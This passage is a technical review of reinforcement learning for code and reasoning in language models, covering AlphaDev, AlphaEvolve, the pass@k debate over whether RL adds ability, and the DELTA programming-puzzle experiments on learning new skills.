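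Third, the checker can give credit for partial progress. Suppose it runs the program on all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 and counts how many numbers end up in the right place. The count starts at 6 out of 18, then rises to 8, 10 and 18 after each of the three compare-and-swap steps described above. The score can therefore guide the search before the program is finished.

A contest problem usually has none of these properties. A program for Backspace must loop over the letters of strings of any length up to a limit, and there are far too many possible strings to test them all. Partial credit is also misleading, because a program that always prints NO passes every test whose answer is NO without getting any closer to a solution. The problem is also stated in prose, which AlphaDev can't read. R1-Zero could attempt such problems because it was pretrained on human text.

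AlphaDev tackled one problem from CodeContests, after DeepMind had turned the problem into an exhaustive set of inputs and outputs. Its program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took about 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. However, AlphaDev was trained separately for this one problem, while a contest system has to solve a new problem within hours, using what it learned from other problems.

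### Shorter and faster programs by other means

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives two counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions, uses no branches, and looks up each number's final position in a small table.

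Ullrich and Hack largely settle this disagreement. They confirm that 17 is the minimum for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, which they presume are the instructions DeepMind's search covered. Neri's programs use other instructions. DeepMind's result therefore holds for programs restricted to those three kinds of instruction, but the published claim was too broad.

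Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ routine and found that AlphaDev's took 6% to 29% longer, depending on the compiler and processor. The compiled C++ version was faster despite being longer, at 18 instructions. Neri thinks someone had very likely written this routine before. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, AlphaDev's routine was slightly faster than Neri's best when run on its own (6.7 against 7.1 milliseconds), but slower as part of two larger sorting programs. Such small differences depend on the machine and the surrounding code, so it is doubtful that AlphaDev's three-number routine was faster than every human-written one.

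The short routines don't always help a larger program either. Justine made a sorting program about 7% faster by replacing them with a simpler method for short lists. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) found limited benefits on random lists with quicksort, a common sorting method.

A more serious objection is that reinforcement learning may have been unnecessary. Ullrich and Hack wrote a conventional search program that builds sorting routines step by step, prioritizing partial routines that leave fewer different orderings to sort. Their search ran on an ordinary computer, whereas AlphaDev used a cluster of specialized chips.

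| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | Ullrich and Hack's search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | About 17.5 hours | 11 minutes |

A slower, exhaustive search also proved that AlphaDev's program for sorting four numbers is as short as possible with these instructions. AlphaDev could not produce such proofs.

Ullrich and Hack, however, built their knowledge of sorting into their search, while AlphaDev had to learn which partial programs were promising. None of the general-purpose methods Ullrich and Hack tried could handle four numbers. Their search also covered only lists of fixed length. For lists of varying length, shorter programs are not reliably faster. AlphaDev beat DeepMind's conventional search on these lists, even when that search started from a nearly optimal program. AlphaDev shows that a checker can replace human examples for short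 routines, but a well-designed search with the same kind of checker works better than RL on the simplest ones.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes, a score selects

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, combines automatic scoring with what a language model has learned from people. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Gemini models are given earlier candidates with their scores and suggest changes to the code. The system runs each new version, keeps promising ones and uses them in later prompts. The models' parameters don't change, so the improvement comes from search rather than from training on the scores.

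AlphaEvolve avoids one of AlphaDev's limits because it uses Gemini, a pretrained model that can already write plausible programs of hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve still needs a score that can distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The textbook method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49 multiplications when applied to matrices of this size. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) described DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which was built on AlphaZero. It found a method that needs 47, but only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for real and complex numbers, by improving a program that searches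 for such methods.

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that avoids complex numbers. The record excludes a method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970, which takes only 46 multiplications but relies on a × b equalling b × a. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Waksman's method can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, which is the main use of Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's.

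## The pass@k experiment of Yue et al. (2025): does the reward add ability or only reliability?

AlphaDev's network started training with no programming skill, so everything it could do afterwards came from its search and the checker's scores. But a language model has already learned from an enormous number of human programs before RL starts. If it solves more problems after RL, the training may have given it a new ability or only made it more likely to write solutions it could already write.

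Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on the same problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts, usually tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more reliable but adds no new abilities and even removes some. Later studies agree that a model loses some solutions during RL but dispute that it gains none.

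### Why the test needs many attempts

A single attempt can't distinguish a problem that a model rarely solves from one it never solves. If the success rate is 2%, the first attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of 128 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore count a problem as within a model's range if any of its attempts is correct. They avoid majority voting because it can discard a correct answer that appears only once.

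Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 21 | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is almost 13 times as likely as the base model to succeed with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 21 attempts. RL helped greatly on one problem and harmed performance on the other, which the average doesn't show.

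When the trained model no longer solves a problem in 128 attempts, its correct answers may also just have become rarer. If RL had lowered the second success rate to 0.5% instead of zero, the trained model would solve that problem 47% of the time with 128 attempts and 99% of the time with 1,000. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually form a correct answer, so the test is only meaningful for practical numbers of attempts.

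To draw a curve, they sample n answers to a problem, with n equal to the largest k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for any smaller k is the chance that k answers drawn from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct programs among 128, this gives 2.3% at k = 1, 22% at k = 10 and 100% at k = 128. At the right-hand end of the curve, one lucky sample decides whether the problem counts as solved. The argument about ability rests on this end, where the estimate for each problem is noisiest.

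### The experiments on code

For programming, Yue and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. CodeR1-Zero started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and it trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems with a pass-or-fail reward. DeepCoder-14B started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues explain that RL on code tends to be unstable and less effective when it starts from a model that has only been pretrained.

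An earlier version of their paper gives figures for CodeR1-Zero on 880 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Attempts | Before RL | After RL (CodeR1-Zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 28.1% |
| 128 | about 50% | 42.8% |

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model, CodeR1-Zero, solved about 38 more problems than the base model, but with 128 attempts it solved about 63 fewer. The base model's curve was still climbing steeply at 128 attempts, while CodeR1-Zero's was levelling off, so more attempts would probably have widened the gap.

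The latest version of the paper uses only the 279 most recent of these problems and shows the results as curves. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the two sets of simpler Python tasks. They tested DeepCoder-14B only on LiveCodeBench, because its answers can run to 32,000 tokens and take a lot of compute to generate. They say the base model catches up with it too, but give no figures.

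Yue et al. also list which problems each model solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The base model solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero solved 20, with 19 in common, so RL lost four problems and gained one. Yue et al. reasonably call the second set an approximate subset of the first, but the individual changes mean little. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all of 128 attempts about 28% of the time, so a second run could easily produce a different list.

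### What the base model would have written anyway

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. For each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, they collected 16 answers from a Qwen2.5-7B base model and 16 from its RL-trained version, then calculated every answer's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers had low perplexities, similar to those of the answers the base model was most likely to write. They infer that RL had shifted the model towards reasoning it was already likely to produce.

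Two mathematics problems are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide one decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the model would need around a million attempts to produce it.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RL and a distilled version, which had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. The distilled model, unlike the RL-trained one, scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. This fits the earlier Backspace example, in which imitation could teach the model a program it would never have written, while RL could not. R1 had learned much of its reasoning by RL, though, so distillation gave the small model what a much larger model had found through exploration.

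Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to how language models explore. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves, because even a game of random moves has a winner. Random tokens almost never make a working program, so RL on a language model needs pretraining to supply plausible attempts. But attempts that differ greatly from the base model's usual output are mostly nonsense and receive no reward, so RL has little chance of finding a good one among them. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration and repeated feedback from the environment as possible solutions.

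### How training loses rare solutions

To follow the loss during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

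Training produced most of its benefit on new problems in the first 150 steps and did most of its damage later. The model's answers also became less varied as training went on. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, including PPO, and all had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on new problems, around the base model's level.

The reward itself does not require this loss. The formula for RL with a KL penalty implies that the optimal model has a higher success rate than the base model on any problem the base model sometimes solves. With β = 0.5, a 2% success rate should rise to about 13%. If it falls to zero instead, training has missed the optimum.

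Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the shrinkage to the small number of attempts per problem during training. If the model's success rate on a problem is 2% and it makes eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that problem. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer before the checker ever rewards it. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found a higher pass@128 with 32 attempts per problem than with eight, although the 32-attempt model also differed in not having finished training.

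Zhou tested the explanation by protecting the problems at risk, which were those the base model failed in all eight attempts. For these problems, Zhou replaced the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The scores below are averages over three training runs on mathematics problems, again with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
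| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Protection improved both scores. Zhou also reports that the problems lost under GRPO were mainly ones the base model solved less than 10% of the time. The detailed counts are hard to reconcile, with about 654 lost problems in that group but only about 201 overall, so the benchmark scores are safer evidence.

RLEF's smaller gain at 10@100 may partly come from the same loss of variety.

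### Lucky answers in mathematics

A mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer, which a model can get right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck inflates base models' scores when the number of attempts is large.

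They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. Checking so much reasoning by hand would take too long, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain of thought several times. They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RL.

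The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

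Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that 20% of attempts reason soundly. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and its standard deviation is about 0.44. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ +1.5 for sound reasoning and (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ −0.4 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as it is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to the right answer. This calculation does not show whether the base model could have produced the same reasoning with more attempts.

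Luck does not explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models solved. The base model had sound reasoning in at least one answer for five of six problems, and the trained model did for four of six.

The objection is weaker for code, because a program has to give the right output on every test and a lucky guess will rarely do that. Flawed reasoning also matters less, because a program that works on all inputs is correct regardless of the reasoning that produced it. But a wrong program can still pass weak tests. If each wrong program had a 0.5% chance of passing, 128 wrong programs would produce at least one false pass 47% of the time. Yue and colleagues did not report how many of the accepted programs were wrong, so some of the base model's lead over CodeR1-Zero may come from false positives.

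### Problems gained and problems lost

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling total does not show that RL teaches nothing new. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. Pass@256 has room to rise only on problems the model has not yet solved, and most updates in ordinary RL come from problems it has already solved.

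They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on 976 others before and after. Before training, the model failed 265 of the 976 in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. The table shows how these results changed after training. Its last two columns give the number of correct answers in 256 attempts, counted after training for problems the model newly solved (gains) and before training for problems it no longer solved (losses).

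| Change | Problems | Two or more correct | Five or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

The net loss of 114 problems therefore includes 38 apparent gains. The model had gained more earlier in training, solving 70 of the 265 problems after two passes through the training data, so later training undid some of those gains.

Many of these changes could be due to chance. If a model's success rate has not changed and only one of the answers in the two sets of 256 attempts is correct, that answer is equally likely to be in either set. With five correct answers, the chance that all of them are in the second set is about 3%. By that standard, there is good evidence for only three gains but for 32 losses, and some of those gains might also be due to chance, given how many problems Yuan and colleagues tracked. Giving the base model another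 256 attempts at the 265 problems would show how many it could solve without further training.

An experiment with the training data provides better support. Yuan and colleagues trained one version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these under ordinary GRPO, but their method makes the failed attempts less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both sets of problems they report. They then developed a method that gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves at least half the time. The results on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, were as follows.

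| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| Plain policy gradient | not compared here | 68.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 37.1% | 78.5% |

Yuan and colleagues' remedy concentrates training on the problems that the model rarely solves, whereas Zhou's keeps the model from changing on those problems and trains it on the rest. Both methods kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level, so a pass-or-fail reward does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But both studies used 7-billion-parameter models and only mathematics problems.

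Stopping training early also helps preserve pass@256. On average over OlympiadBench and Minerva, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Larger models, longer training and code

The two models in Yue and colleagues' code experiments are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, and CodeR1-Zero was trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Wen and colleagues relay a suggestion from ProRL, a study of prolonged RL, that earlier experiments stopped before real exploration could begin and covered too few kinds of task. Longer training alone is unlikely to change the result, since pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer on the same 2,000 problems, but training on more varied problems might.

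Some evidence from code also points the other way. Wen and colleagues cite an NVIDIA team whose RL-trained model improved at up to 1,024 attempts and stayed ahead of its base model on LiveCodeBench. In the 2026 version of their paper, they claim that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves in programming too. CodeR1-Zero's losses therefore cannot be generalized to all RL on code. The models differ in their starting points, training data and methods, and no one has isolated which of these determines the outcome.

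*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, to compare versions of the open model OLMo 2 after fine-tuning and after RL.

| Model size and task | Pass@1, fine-tuned | Pass@1, RL | Pass@8, fine-tuned | Pass@8, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HumanEval | 42.0% | 40.6% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| 7B, MBPP | 28.3% | 27.1% | 32.6% | 30.5% |
| 13B, HumanEval | 44.8% | 45.3% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
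| 13B, MBPP | 35.3% | 37.4% | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| 32B, HumanEval | 53.4% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| 32B, MBPP | 39.8% | 38.1% | 46.1% | 42.0% |

With one attempt, RL was ahead in three of the six comparisons, and with eight attempts it was ahead in two, so it had no clear advantage on code. It helped a great deal in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on a set of school problems was 17.8% after fine-tuning and 74.3% after RL. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward suited mathematics better than code. But they do not establish that OLMo 2's training rewarded programs for passing tests, so the result is weak evidence about that kind of reward. Eight attempts are also too few to find the limits of what a model can do.

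### The base model's limit and the best human author

Even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model, RL could still produce a system that outperforms the best human programmer. On their account, RL is limited to programs that the base model can write in a realistic number of attempts, but these can include programs that are not in its training data. For example, AlphaCode learned from human programs and solved new problems whose solutions it could not have seen.

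Suppose a new problem requires two techniques that no programmer in the training data ever combined, and the base model combines them correctly once in 500 attempts. RL then raises the success rate to 90%. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the model has gained no new ability, because the base model already had an 86% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. But the model now reliably writes a program that none of those programmers had written.

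Reliability also matters more in a contest than pass@k suggests, because submissions are limited. If only 2% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, submitting ten chosen at random solves it just 18% of the time, whereas a model with a 90% success rate usually needs only one submission.

Whether RL can take a model beyond its base model is a separate question. DELTA examines the clearest test cases, which are problems where the base model's measured success rate is zero.

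## DELTA (2025): teaching programs the base model never produced

Suppose a model writes a correct program for some problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has only about a 0.6% chance of including a correct one. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a group without one. The checker has to run about 156 groups, on average, to find one program to reward.

DELTA is a collection of generated programming problems that tests whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it never solved before training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a model with 4 billion parameters on a type of problem that it had never solved in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved every test problem of that type.

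### A puzzle language with no published solutions

The problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours such as BRRB (B for blue, R for red). Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with no variables or arithmetic. A program is a network of nodes of two main kinds. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape.

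Sun and colleagues generated 14 families of problems from templates. In the HAS family, the program must accept a tape if it contains a given pattern, such as BRRR. The family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems, each with its own pattern. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 0% at pass@128.

That zero shows that success is very rare, but it doesn't rule success out. The model made 128 attempts at each of 100 problems and failed all 12,800 times. An average success rate above about one in 4,300 is therefore unlikely, but a rate of one in 10,000 would fit the result.

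The design rules out recall of memorized solutions better than contest problems do. People publish solutions to contest problems, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one. Solutions to the original game existed only as pictures on old websites, and the text language and problem families are new, so the base model cannot have seen a finished program of this kind.

The base model's training had, however, covered the underlying idea. When asked to find BRRR, the base model planned a finite-state machine, a textbook device that here tracks how much of the pattern has appeared so far. But its program rejected the robot at the first wrong colour. On the tape BBRRR, it matched the first B and rejected the robot at the second, although the model's own explanation listed this tape as accepted. The trained model's program treats an unexpected B as the possible start of a new match. RL therefore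 taught the model to carry out a familiar plan correctly in a language that was new to it.

### Partial credit first, then pass or fail

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and compared three rewards.

| Reward | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail throughout | No progress |
| Share of tests passed throughout | The share rises for about 100 steps and levels off, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
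| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | Under 1% of programs pass for about 450 steps after the switch, then the rate jumps to nearly 100% |

Partial credit lets GRPO learn from differences between programs even when none passes every test. Suppose five of ten test tapes contain BRRR, and one of those five begins with it. A program that rejects every tape passes five tests. One that finds the pattern only at the start passes six, and one that also handles BBRRR might pass seven. If 15 attempts score 0.5 and one scores 0.6, the better attempt has an advantage of about +3.9. A lone success among 16 attempts would get the same advantage under a pass-or-fail reward, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

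The example also suggests why training with partial credit stalls. Half-right programs already earn most of the reward, and the next improvement may require changing several nodes at once. After the switch, only complete solutions earn any reward.

Training may need only a few complete solutions to get started. Each training step uses 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01%, this gives one passing program about every 13 steps, or about 35 in 450 steps. All the HAS problems have the same kind of solution, so a success on one pattern also helps with the others. A hard problem in a mixed collection may have no similar problems to help in this way, and Sun and colleagues warn that training on large mixed sets dilutes the signal from the hardest cases.

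DELTA calls the jump "grokking", meaning sudden improvement after a long period without any, and describes it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The policy gradient can produce the same curve without any such moment, because progress is slow while success is rare, as in the Backspace example. If a model chooses between one correct and one wrong program, going from a 0.01% success rate to 1% takes about 90 times as long as going from 1% to 50%. A steadily growing success rate would therefore look flat for most of the run and then appear to jump.

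The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS. Sun and colleagues found that 100 training steps with partial credit also made training faster and steadier on a problem family that the base model occasionally solved. The evidence is mixed for ordinary programming problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found no benefit over a pass-or-fail reward, while *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports gains from a corrected form of partial credit.

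The recipe failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the program must put colours such as BR at the front of the tape. Painters can only add to the end, so one solution is to paint a yellow marker followed by BR, move the original colours one by one from the front to the back, and then remove the marker. With partial credit, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, but no program passed them all.

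### Attempts to shorten the flat period

A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, so Sun and colleagues looked for ways to make the jump happen earlier. First, they saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group whenever the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. They also tried showing the model the tests it had failed and letting it continue, as RLEF does. The jump again came earlier, but this method made training less stable, and the model often stuck to its wrong solution.

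A curriculum of easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if the problems were related to the target. The model first trained on three basic families of problems. One copy then practised on REGEX, where a tape must match a repeating pattern, and another on COMPR, where the program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. The two families are about equally difficult for language models. The copy trained on REGEX went on to master HAS almost completely, while the copy trained on COMPR stayed at a low pass rate. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern matching that REGEX and HAS share.

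### Transfer to harder, combined and unusual problems

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a more familiar task: writing a Python function that predicts where objects bouncing inside polygonal containers will be at a given time. The model trained on 6,000 basic problems from six families, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. The base model solved a few of these, so a pass-or-fail reward was enough. The pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

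| Test problems | Pass rate after RL |
|---|---|
| Same families, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard level | Below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near zero |

The results on the combined problems are the most striking, because the model had trained on each complication only separately and solved almost none of the combinations before RL. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, found that models which had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can join two pieces of a simulation, whereas a math problem may need a new line of argument.

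DELTA interprets the model's failure on periodic paths as an inability to find new strategies, but the model's simulators may instead have been too inaccurate. The laws of motion are the same as in training, so an accurate general simulator should handle these cases as well.

DELTA also includes families of contest problems, but the training experiments used only the puzzles and the simulations, so it is uncertain how well the recipe works for contest programming.

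### Making single steps more reliable

Other researchers have studied how RL combines known skills in even simpler settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts by calculating how success rates multiply over several steps. If a task needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the success rate for each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole task to about 17% (0.7⁵). A moderate improvement in each step can therefore look like a new ability.

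They tested this with four systems of symbols that follow unfamiliar rules. In one, letters stand for numbers, so combining B,C,D with C,C,C gives D,E,F. They used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations each. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on these. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

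The gains had a cost, as the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as outside the model's ability if the model fails all 128 attempts. But on the five-step task in their example, where the model succeeds 0.24% of the time, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### When the steps are known but the combination never appears

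*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which the model has mastered every step but cannot combine them. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. F followed by G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem combines two to four operations and includes both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string, so the model gets no credit for a final answer that is right by chance.

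Qu first trained copies of three small models to imitate different sets of examples, then applied the same 150 steps of GRPO to each copy. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL. "Combined examples" are worked solutions that use both operations.

| Imitation before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
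| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the second row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly on their own, yet RL improved only Gemma. Qu found from the training logs that RL worked on Gemma because, before RL, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. As few as six successes in 128,000 attempts may have been enough. A hundred worked examples gave the other two models a similar starting point.

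Other experiments also suggest that training has to include some examples of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five subproblems worked only when the model had already imitated chains of two. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. After a model had learned string functions separately, RL taught it to combine them, including in longer chains than it had practised. Next-token prediction on the same data did not teach it to do this. But the RL problems had to require combination, since the paper reports that RL on single functions improved only those functions.

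This last finding seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose models trained only on single operations. Their models may already have known how to work through an expression one operation at a time and failed only because of errors within steps. Practising single steps would then be enough, but a model that does not know how to link steps needs practice on combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) suggests that such practice carries over to longer chains. When training included problems made by joining two others, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems made from three rose from 40% to 69%.

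### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined imitation and RL in a similar way for mathematics. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then picked ten problems it had solved only after many attempts and ten it had not solved at all, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to these 20. After that, they trained it with RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

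Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved. The trained models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

It is unclear how much of this was new ability. One of the starting models had learned from DeepSeek-R1 but solved a surprisingly low 15% of a standard set of questions with one attempt. Something in the test setup, such as a length limit, may have lowered the base models' scores, and training may partly have taught them to cope with it. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the three rounds of RL.

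### When a final verdict can teach the steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask the question mathematically. In their model of RL, the system already has all the skills it needs and only has to learn which to use at each step. It receives a reward only if the final result is correct. Everything depends on a ratio for each choice:

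ρ = P(success if the system makes this choice) / P(success if it does not).

On average, training makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If ρ for the correct choice at every step of the solution always exceeds 1 by at least a fixed margin, the number of training steps needed grows at most with the square of the solution's length.

Some problems have almost no margin. Suppose the system must work out which of 20 bits count towards a sum and report whether the sum is odd or even. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so getting one more bit right helps only if all the others are right too. The margin is 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 524,000, and learning time grows exponentially with the number of bits.

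The base model also affects the result of training. In a simple example, a solution has two steps, and each can use method A or method B. Using A twice always works, using B twice works on half the problems, and mixing them always fails. If the model picks A with probability p at each step, starting with A succeeds with probability p and starting with B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, so A has the advantage only if p is above one third. Training leads to A and a perfect score if p starts at 40%, but to B and a pass rate of 50% if p starts at 20%.

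Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, argue that learning also depends on how the training problems vary in length. In their theory, a final verdict can teach short combinations, but for long ones the initial gradient is close to zero. Mixing lengths solves this if they increase in small steps, because progress on easier problems makes the next ones learnable. Large gaps produce long plateaus followed by jumps, as in DELTA. DELTA's curriculum experiment shows that small gaps in difficulty are not sufficient, since COMPR was no harder than REGEX and still did not help.

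### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Wang and colleagues say that it is, because a model that fails in all of many attempts lacks the ability, even if it can do the separate steps. If they are right, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model at any practical number of attempts. If RL has taught a general skill and not just particular answers, the model should also manage combinations it never practised. DELTA's simulation results and those of Yuan and colleagues support this second prediction.

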